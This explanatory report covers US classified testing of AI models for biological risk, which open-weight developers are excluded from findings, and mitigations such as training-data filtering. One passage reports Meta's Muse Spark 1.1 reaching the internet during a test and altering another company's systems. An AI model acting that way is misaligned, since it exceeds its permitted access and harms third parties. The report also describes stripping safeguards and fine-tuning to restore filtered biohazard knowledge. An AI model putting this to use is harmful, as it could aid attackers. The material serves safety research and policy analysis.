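# Open-Weight AI Developers and Classified Findings on Biological Risk

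## How governments test AI models for biological risk, and what classification does to the results

The United States government tests some artificial intelligence (AI) models to find out whether they could help a person make or use a biological weapon. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, arranges much of this testing. It has agreements with five companies that allow for testing in classified settings. These companies mostly sell access to their strongest models rather than releasing the models themselves. If the government classifies a result, only people with a security clearance and a reason to know it may see it.

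Suppose two companies each have a model that can guide a beginner through a stage of laboratory work they could not otherwise complete. One company has an agreement with CAISI. Government testers find the dangerous capability before release, an official briefs an employee who holds a clearance, and the company corrects the model or adds stronger filters. The other company has no agreement and no employees with clearances. Unaware of what the government knows about models of that kind, it publishes its model for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies afterward.

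The case is invented, and nothing on the public record shows that it has happened, but parts of it closely resemble real events. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the effect of early notice on one closed model, with no classification involved. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, received OpenAI's unreleased flagship model on October 26, 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the outer filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one of SecureBio's misuse tests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all of them, and the public release followed on November 17. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the correction strengthened an inner layer of protection rather than fixing a weakness that ordinary users could have exploited.

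GLM-5.2, by contrast, is a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The safety non-profit SaferAI put it only a few months behind leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cyber and biology tasks, The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, citing TechCrunch. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks. Similar scores make it reasonable to ask whether a finding about one model is relevant to others, though they do not prove that GLM-5.2 shares any particular dangerous capability with a closed model.

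### What the tests measure

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. A closed laboratory keeps the weights of its strongest models private and sells access to the models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes that users of an open-weight model can remove its safety controls, which customers of Claude or ChatGPT cannot do directly. A closed laboratory can also add a filter or cut off a customer months after release, while an open-weight developer cannot do this for copies that others have already downloaded.

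A biological risk finding is a test result or a judgment about how far a model would help someone cause harm with a biological agent. Many such findings center on uplift, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* uses to mean the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. Researchers often set a harder comparison. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, in a February 2026 paper that the Hindustan Times quoted in *Silicon meets DNA*, asked whether models let novices perform better than they would with the internet alone. The internet comparison is more useful for policy because someone without the model would still have a search engine, so this section uses uplift in that sense.

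The government has published little about how its biology tests work, but a chemistry test gives some idea of the method. Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, developed DualChem with CAISI. Experts selected its 600 questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. The questions cover topics where the same answer could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. According to FedScoop, the roughly 30 leading models that Scale tested answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. The models also answered most of the questions that they had identified as potentially dangerous. Scale does not release the test data because models learn widely distributed tests, after which a high score means little. Part of the secrecy around government testing may likewise be meant to keep scores meaningful, rather than to protect information about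 weapons.

Unlike DualChem's accuracy score, which measures a model's knowledge, a refusal test measures whether the model will provide it. The most detailed recent CAISI report on an open-weight model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), tests only refusal in biology. Testers downloaded the published weights and ran the model on CAISI's own servers. They asked it a private set of sensitive biological questions and recorded how often it complied and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, but less often than other Chinese ones. The benchmark does not grade accuracy, so a fluent wrong answer counts as compliance.

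Such a score has limited meaning for an open-weight model. CAISI warned that whoever hosts the model can get round its safeguards, and it treated its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The capability that remains once the refusals are gone matters more. The report has a section on cyber capability but none on the capability to help with biological misuse. CAISI may not have measured that capability, or may have measured it and withheld the result.

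### CAISI, its taskforce and the five agreements

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after a 2023 executive order on AI. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches an executive order to call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes that order's effects on the space agency.

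Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million and says its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), gets nearly six times as much. It also notes that no federal agency or AI company is legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

In November 2024 CAISI formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which pools expertise from across the government. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The Defense Department's members included the NSA, the signals intelligence agency, and the Energy Department's included ten national laboratories.

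The taskforce's remit included chemical and biological security from the start, alongside nuclear security, cybersecurity and other fields. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. Several of these members routinely handle classified work and can contribute knowledge of weapons that a standards agency would not normally have.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The memoranda gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026.

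The May announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives a fuller account of these arrangements. Developers frequently provide versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the taskforce. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to NIST, the agreements support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, which implies that at least some results reach the developer.

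According to the same NIST announcement, the agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* went further, reporting that the models will undergo testing in such environments. NIST's wording establishes only that the agreements permit this testing. It does not specify how many tests have taken place there, on which models, or whether any concerned biology.

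It is also unclear how far the same terms bind the two older partners, OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson told Axios that their partnerships are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The most likely reading is that all five companies now work under similar terms, but this is an inference because the administration has not disclosed the details of the agreements.

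NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* page lists among the centre's tasks evaluations that focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI leads *unclassified* evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also coordinates with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies, which may also conduct evaluations. If a classified biological test exists, one of those partners may well have run it, and the results may be held by an agency other than the one that signed the agreement.

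### How a result becomes classified, and who may then see it

The basic rules of classification come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. The power to classify information in the first instance belongs only to the president, the vice president, agency heads and others whom the president designates, and officials to whom they delegate it. The information must be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control. It must also fall into a listed category, such as the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, or scientific matters relating to national security. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The classification level is Confidential if the expected damage is not serious, Secret if it is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave.

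A government test of a model's help with biological weapons could easily meet these conditions, because the result might reveal a workable route to harm or show what the government knows about such weapons. A company's test of its own model normally falls outside the rules because the government neither owns nor controls the result. Information is not classified simply because it comes from a classified room. An official must decide that the particular piece of information meets the standard, or someone must draw it from material that is already classified, in which case the original marking carries over. The order forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition, but outsiders who cannot see a finding are poorly placed to check why it was classified.

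A person needs three things to see a classified finding. An agency must have judged them eligible, which is what people usually mean by a security clearance. They must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. They must also have a need to know, meaning that someone authorised to hold the information has decided that they require it for a lawful government purpose. A scientist with a Top Secret clearance for work on satellites is therefore not entitled to see a Secret report on AI and biology without a need to know.

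A government agency or a cleared employer has to sponsor anyone who applies for a clearance. Investigators then look into matters such as the person's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record. Only US citizens are eligible. In rare cases the government grants a non-citizen with unusual expertise a limited authorisation to see particular information, but this is not a clearance and does not extend to Top Secret material.

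The company needs approval of its own. A facility clearance is a decision that an organisation, as distinct from a person, may have access to classified information, and federal rules for contractors govern it under the National Industrial Security Program. It works roughly as follows:

1. A government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors the company, on the ground that it needs classified information for actual work. A company cannot sponsor itself.
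2. The company must exist under US law and have its place of business in the United States or its territories.
3. Its senior manager and the officials responsible for security must obtain personal clearances. The company must formally exclude other directors and executives from access if they have none.
4. The government examines foreign ownership, control or influence: who holds the shares, who can appoint directors, where the debt and revenue come from. Some foreign ownership is acceptable if the company adopts safeguards, such as a board that keeps the foreign owner away from classified work. If the government finds no arrangement sufficient, it refuses the clearance.
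5. If classified documents are to stay on the premises, the company needs separate approval for storing them, and for any computer that processes them.

These steps take time and money, and they require a legal entity with managers. A volunteer project with contributors in a dozen countries has no legal entity to which the government could grant a facility clearance.

Classification restricts who can hear a finding even inside a cleared company. Suppose a safety researcher with a clearance learns of a classified finding that her employer's next model performs alarmingly well on a particular biological task. She may discuss it only with colleagues who have the right clearance and a need to know, and only in a place approved for the purpose. She may not tell the engineers who train the model if they lack either, or a founder who has no clearance, and she may not email it over the company's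 ordinary network. She also may not give the engineers an instruction that would reveal the finding unless the government approves an unclassified wording. Her obligation continues after she leaves the company and applies even if the finding leaks to the press. If she breaches it, she can lose her clearance and, in serious cases, be prosecuted.

So a testing agreement does not guarantee a company access to classified findings. The company may have few employees, or none, who could read a given result. None of the public accounts of the five agreements includes the number of people at those companies who hold suitable clearances.

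### What is not public

The public record shows that the programme covers biology and that the agreements allow classified testing, but it is not publicly known whether the government has classified any biological finding about an AI model. The five companies are probably better placed than others to hear about such a finding because they hold the agreements. No public document shows that any of them has received one that an open-weight developer did not.

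The clearest official commitment to classified testing of AI models concerns cyber risk rather than biological risk. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a classified process to assess cyber capabilities, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Outsiders have also lost access to some unclassified information. In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down its announcement of the three new agreements, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story. Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials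 about those reports and urged that CAISI be able to publish its research, in a letter published on June 30 (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to justify the missing agreement documents and the blocked reports.

The pause was not complete. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on July 17. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint examination of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose weights were due for release by July 27. Both reports concern Chinese models, and neither gives a measure of biological uplift.

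A result that CAISI has not published may still be unclassified. It may contain a company's trade secrets or test questions that would lose their value if published, or officials may have decided not to publish it. Officials could share an unclassified result with an open-weight developer who has no security clearance, subject to any confidentiality they owe the company whose model they tested. To share a classified result, they would need a recipient with a clearance and a need to know, or a version with the classified parts removed.

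Transformer observed that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found nothing that the companies thought worth listing, the companies left out its findings at its request, or some of its findings are classified.

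## Which open-weight developers are shut out, and by what

The five companies with CAISI agreements make up a small part of the field. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Open-weight developers range from OpenAI, which holds an agreement, to Chinese start-ups that American officials could not ordinarily brief on a classified finding, so publishing weights does not by itself shut a developer out.

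### Exclusion and exemption

A developer can miss a classified biological finding for four different reasons, and each has a different remedy.

The clearance rules may bar the developer, as they bar any foreign company. A barred developer could learn of the finding only if the government changed the rules, made an exception or produced an unclassified version.

A programme's design may exclude a developer. Officials choose which kinds of model to test and which companies to consult, and the developer may not fit their criteria. They could change those criteria without changing the clearance rules.

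A developer may be shut out because the government never offered it an agreement. An American start-up might meet every legal condition, or be able to with a sponsor, and still have no contact at CAISI. An invitation would be enough to start, although clearances would take longer.

The developer may also have declined to seek an agreement. Working with government testers takes staff time and means handing over unreleased models, and the result may be unwelcome. A small company, though, may not have known it could seek an agreement, and outsiders cannot tell this apart from a deliberate choice.

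Being exempt from submitting a model for testing is different from being excluded from information. Developers are often both, because a model that nobody tests yields no finding. But an exempt company may have close ties to the officials who run the tests and learn a good deal from them. A closed laboratory with no cleared staff, on the other hand, could be expected to submit its model but be unable to read the classified part of the result.

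### The June order and the August framework

The reported exemption for open-weight developers grew out of Executive Order 14409, an order about hacking that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up two things.

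One was a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The process sets a threshold, and the NSA director decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models". Officials are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the officials.

The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. It could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order states that none of this should be read as a mandatory licence or permit for new models. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days of access,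 and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

The order mentions neither biology nor open weights. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) likewise describes the threshold as one of cyber capability. A model that gave dangerous help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would therefore not count as a covered frontier model. The order and the framework that followed it are relevant to biology only as a precedent for how this administration set up one classified testing programme and whom it brought in. No public document shows that officials plan a similar programme for biology.

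The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who spoke to reporters about a White House meeting with technology companies on August 4. Three such people told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the policy would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. The Wall Street Journal's Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, described an exemption for open models made by American companies. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, added that officials had told the leading American companies that Chinese open-weight models would also be exempt. The three accounts are compatible, but all rely on anonymous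 sources and none quotes the framework.

The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. There is no known report of a change to the exemption between October and December 2026. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the exemption still stands, because the administration could amend an unpublished framework without announcing it.

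The exemption's importance depends on how voluntary the programme is. Ramkumar reports that industry executives think bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points to the government's leverage through procurement, research funding and export controls. If companies feel obliged to take part, the exemption relieves open-weight developers of a real burden.

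Nobody has made public whether an open-weight developer that wants a test can have one. The order refers to developers in general and would allow it. If the framework does too, the exemption does not disadvantage open-weight developers. If officials turn a developer away because it intends to publish its weights, the exemption also deliberately shuts open-weight developers out.

The 30-day window suggests that officials had closed releases in mind. It runs until the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which implies that a chosen few get the model before everyone else. An open-weight developer can also release in stages, but the last stage is irreversible, and the developer would most want to hear from the government before that stage.

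The argument for the exemption does not carry over easily from hacking to biology. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet match the most advanced capabilities of the top American ones, and CAISI's cyber results support this. The gap may be smaller in biology. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, describes her team's recent study of several open-weight models. The team found that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. Guerra also cautions that information from a model is one small step on a long path to an attack. Her study therefore counts against assuming that open-weight models lag too far behind to be worth testing for biology, though it does not show that the models are dangerous.

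MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, answers another argument for the exemption, that reviewing an open-weight model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. He replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, and that this is no reason to exempt closed models from review. The argument for the exemption also applies only to tests of whether a model refuses requests, not to tests of its underlying capability.

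### Where particular developers stand

Publishing weights does not bar a developer, and OpenAI is the clearest example. It has an agreement with CAISI and publishes the weights of gpt-oss, which CAISI has used as an American reference model in its reports on Chinese models. Google has an agreement through Google DeepMind and publishes the Gemma models. If testers found something alarming in one of these companies' closed models, and employees with clearances learned of it, the company could consider it before its next open release, within the limits on what those employees may pass on. It is unclear whether the agreements also cover testing models whose weights the companies intend to publish. Google and Microsoft, which also has an agreement, signed a July letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation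 and can lack oversight*.

Meta is harder to place. It is a large American company, so neither its size nor its nationality prevents a clearance, but it is not among the five companies with announced agreements. MacCarthy points out that Muse Spark 1.1 is closed, but that Meta plans to release the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. During a cybersecurity test by an outside firm, version 1.1 got onto the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Under the reported framework, a closed version could be subject to review and an open one exempt, even if the two had nearly the same abilities. Meta may avoid review for both versions, since Ramkumar's sources thought that it and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to submit models because the framework covers only state-of-the-art cyber capability.

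Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI companies use to train their models, and it also publishes open-weight models. Ramkumar names it as one of the developers that the framework exempts, but Campus Technology reports that representatives of Nvidia and Meta attended the White House discussions of the framework. It is not known whether Nvidia has been told about any biological findings.

Companies with better standing with the administration seem to have had more access to the framework. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft before the meeting and sent joint comments, and that the White House accepted one of their requests. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that smaller and open-source companies were generally not part of the conversations. This concerns a cyber programme, but a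 company with regular contacts in the White House is also more likely to learn that a biological testing programme exists and whom to ask about it.

Reflection AI, an American start-up that MacCarthy names among the makers of exempt models, has no announced agreement. If its ownership raises no difficulty, the clearance rules would not bar it outright, but it would still need a sponsor. It is not publicly known whether either CAISI or the company has approached the other. For a firm of this kind, the most likely explanation is that nobody has made an offer. The government could more easily reach such a developer than any of the foreign ones.

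The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a non-profit in Seattle that publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. Its non-profit status does not rule out working with CAISI, since NIST lists a research and development agreement between CAISI and another non-profit, OpenMined. The five companies have testing agreements instead, so the OpenMined agreement shows only that CAISI can sign contracts with non-profits. A more awkward problem for Ai2 is that after a briefing it would have to change its training data or methods without explaining why, and because it publishes how it builds its models, readers could compare the new release with the old.

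Academic makers of biological models may have the most to learn from a biological finding and the least connection to the programmes described so far. The Arc Institute, a research institute in California, publishes the Evo models, which learn from genome sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. According to the Hindustan Times, Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that attack bacteria. Such a model would never cross a threshold based on hacking, so the cyber framework would miss it even without an exemption for open weights. The five announced agreements are all with companies best known for general-purpose models. An academic group would also be harder for officials to brief, because many of its members are foreign students and its work depends on publication.

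Mistral, the leading French developer, publishes the weights of many of its models. The clearance rules bar its French parent company, but an American subsidiary could apply, subject to a review of the French ownership. The United States can also share classified information with an allied government, such as France's, under a security agreement, and that government could then brief one of its country's companies if the United States consented. Nothing public suggests that this has happened with a biological finding about AI.

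Moonshot AI and DeepSeek face political hostility as well as the clearance rules. Both are Chinese, so neither has a realistic prospect of finding a sponsor, and closing their weights would not bring them any nearer to a classified briefing. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and improperly extracting data from American models, The Straits Times reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented CAISI's first report on DeepSeek as a comparison of American and "adversary AI".

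### When the government tests a model without its maker

The government needs a closed laboratory's cooperation to test a model before release, but once a developer has published a model's weights, testers can download them like anyone else. This may partly explain why open-weight developers have so few agreements. It also means the government can still test a model that is exempt from the August framework.

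CAISI has done this repeatedly with Chinese models. The administration's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading models from China, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI later evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). The table lists these evaluations with the two later reports, on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

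| Model | Published | Fields covered | Biological misuse | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 30, 2025 | 19 benchmarks, with results on cyber, software, hijacking of AI agents, resistance to misuse and political bias | None named in the summary | NIST |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | December 12, 2025 | Cyber, software, scientific knowledge, mathematics, censorship | None reported | CAISI |
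| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 1, 2026 | Cyber, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning, mathematics | None reported | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 17, 2026 | General capability, cyber, security of AI agents, safeguards | Willingness to answer sensitive questions, and the detail given | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 23, 2026 | Cyber only, jointly with the British AISI | None reported | NIST |

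The first DeepSeek evaluation included "overtly malicious requests", and some of these may have concerned biology, but NIST's summary does not list their subjects. The science tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro did include biology olympiad problems and research-level questions. These measure ordinary scientific ability, so a high score does not show whether the model would be useful to an attacker.

Only the GLM-5.2 report clearly covers biological misuse, and it measures how readily the model complies with harmful requests rather than how capable it is. CAISI ran its safeguard tests on other Chinese models for comparison, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. It did not test any model with its built-in refusals removed. The British AISI has also published results on the cyber capability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

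CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 shows that a developer can know little about how its model is tested. CAISI did not use Z.ai's own service, so Z.ai would not have seen the test questions arrive. Z.ai could read the result when it became public on July 17, a month after releasing the weights, but it still did not learn what the biological questions were.

If CAISI had kept the biological result to itself, Z.ai might never have learned about the test. The same could happen to an American developer. A national laboratory could download a model from Reflection AI or Ai2, find that it gives real help with some stage of weapons work, and classify the result. The order's provision for sharing assessments "as appropriate" covers only cyber capabilities, and even those assessments can be withheld. The developer would have no agreement that led it to expect a report and no reason to ask for one, so it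 might later publish a stronger model with the same problem.

A warning is most useful before a model's weights are public, and the release of Kimi K3 shows that there can be time to give one. Moonshot made the model available on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. CAISI and AISI released their cyber findings on July 23, four days before that date. They ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. A biological finding in those few days could have reached Moonshot while it still had sole control of the weights, but only if the finding was unclassified and officials were willing to share it with a Chinese company.

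Developers without any government contact can still learn from tests outside government. For example, they can read RAND's published work on open-weight models without a clearance. Many developers may not be looking very hard. Paskov and colleagues proposed four evaluation practices suited to open-weight models and found that only one of the 37 families met all four, while most met none. This doesn't show who has asked the government for help, but it makes it less safe to assume that every developer without an agreement wants one.

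### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab is a newer example of a biological programme built around a few company partners. The British government announced the lab in October 2026, with £100 million of public money. Bloomberg reported the announcement (Reid 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*), and The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted the government's description of the lab (*Great Britain*).

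It names four company partners, which do not include Meta, Nvidia or Mistral. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models through its biodefence programme. Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in model credits, along with access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and aims to provide access to its models. Basecamp Research, a British life sciences company, will contribute its biological models and expertise.

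Being named here does not mean that a company will receive secret findings. The lab will be an independent non-profit, and its first projects are to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. Testing AI models remains the main business of AISI, which received more money in the same package. The government also says the lab will work with other companies and with academic institutions, in Britain and abroad.

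The list of founding partners shows what a company needs to become one. OpenAI and Anthropic brought up to £200 million in credits between them, along with access to models that outsiders cannot otherwise use freely. An open-weight developer cannot offer privileged access to a model that anyone may download. The lab could use that model without speaking to its developer, who, without a partnership, would miss whatever the partners learn informally from working with government biologists.

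### Whether anyone has asked and been refused

No known public account describes an open-weight developer asking the US government for a biological finding and being turned down. The nearest documented case is a request for rules rather than findings. In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the August framework, Stan reports. They argued that secrecy favours the biggest laboratories and leaves everyone else uninformed. Five Democratic senators had already called for a public framework in a letter on August 3, according to Campus Technology. They requested an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary, and asked how a developer could appeal against a decision.

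The lack of publicly recorded refusals is hard to interpret. A start-up that hopes to work with the government has little reason to publicise a rejection, and officials might be unable to confirm that the finding exists. Perhaps more often, the developer doesn't ask because it has no way of knowing about the finding.

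## What a developer can do about a dangerous capability before releasing weights

How much that ignorance matters depends on what the developer could do with the finding. A closed laboratory has more options because it still controls its model after launch. Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned the accounts, reported them and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News points out that this was possible partly because Claude runs on a closed system that Anthropic oversees. A closed laboratory can also withdraw a model that is already on sale, or add a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers.

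*BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how well models refuse hazardous biological requests, gives an idea of how much a hosted model can change after launch. Researchers tested four closed models in May 2026 and again on July 2. The score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by 28 percentage points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell by 15 and xAI's Grok 4.20 by 12. The scores don't show why the models changed, so they are not evidence that any laboratory acted on a finding.

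An open-weight developer can publish a classifier alongside its model, but anyone who runs the model can switch the classifier off. Companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot also sell access to their own models and can filter those requests, but a person planning misuse would download the weights instead. After releasing the weights, the developer can only improve its next model and ask websites to stop distributing the current one. The most important thing about a finding of danger is therefore when the developer learns of it.

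The amount of detail matters too, because officials may be willing to share part of a classified finding. At a minimum, they could share a threshold result, meaning only whether a model crosses some line of concern. They could go further and name the area of biology where the danger lies. Full detail would include the test questions, the model's answers and the reasons experts found them alarming.

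### Data filtering

Data filtering means removing hazardous material from the training data so that the model does not learn it. A well-filtered model contains much less hazardous knowledge, whereas training a model to refuse leaves that knowledge in place, where an attacker may be able to reach it. The drawback is that the developer has to filter before the main training run, which may end months before release.

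*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of data filtering. The team, mainly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed mainly in whether and how strictly the team had filtered their training data.

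The filter had two stages. Software first searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. The team had used a language model to draw up the list of terms from 24,453 scientific documents. More than 91 percent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The rest went to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to separate those that dealt with a hazardous subject from those that only shared its vocabulary. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the search flagged, about 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training run. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing that training took.

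The team tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the team kept only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. It also prepared a harder version of 1,076 questions that did not show the model the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense did not drop noticeably.

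The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the finished models on 305 million tokens of text about the hazardous subjects. The filtered models stayed resistant to this for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). Earlier protections, which developers add after the main training run, had lasted several hundred steps at most. Further training on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the main alternative protection the team tested.

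These are good results, but a determined attacker could easily run 10,000 training steps. The training took about 17 hours on two processors and used roughly 0.06 percent as much text as the models' original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power. The public dataset they used and its test cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Filtering would probably hinder a lone amateur much more than a state weapons programme, which has its own experts and documents.

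Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. Someone who has the right paper could read it without a model, so the extra help may be small. Human experts search the web for specialist answers more effectively than novices do, and the same may hold for models. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that researchers had not directly tested this on complex, realistic tasks.

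OpenAI's results with its open-weight model gpt-oss are less encouraging. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data and also cut several biology datasets by about half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. With refusals removed from both, the two models performed about equally well on biology. The comparison is rough because the models differed in other ways, but it suggests that halving the data on a subject does little to reduce a model's ability in it. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* aimed to remove every relevant document, which may explain much of the difference in results.

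To filter its data, a developer needs to know the topic's name and roughly where the topic ends. A threshold result doesn't identify what to remove. Full detail might allow a narrower filter that spares more harmless biology, but *Deep Ignorance* describes an effective filter built entirely from datasets that outside researchers can obtain. An open-weight developer therefore doesn't need a classified finding to filter subjects that already appear in such datasets.

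WMDP-Bio is only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. If government testers learned that the danger lay in a subject outside the public datasets, a careful developer could filter out everything those datasets cover and still miss it. The developer also cannot copy a larger company's filter, because O'Brien and colleagues report that by August 2025 several leading companies had mentioned filtering their data, but none had said precisely what it removed or how it checked the result.

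A developer that learns which topic is dangerous before training can filter it out of the training data with less than 1 percent extra computing, if its overhead is similar to that in *Deep Ignorance*. If it learns only after training, it has to repeat most or all of the run to get the same protection.

### Filtering in biological models

The Arc Institute excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, its model of genetic sequences, so that the model would be poor at working with them. This approach appears to be less robust than filtering text. A model trained on many other organisms may learn general patterns that also apply to the excluded viruses.

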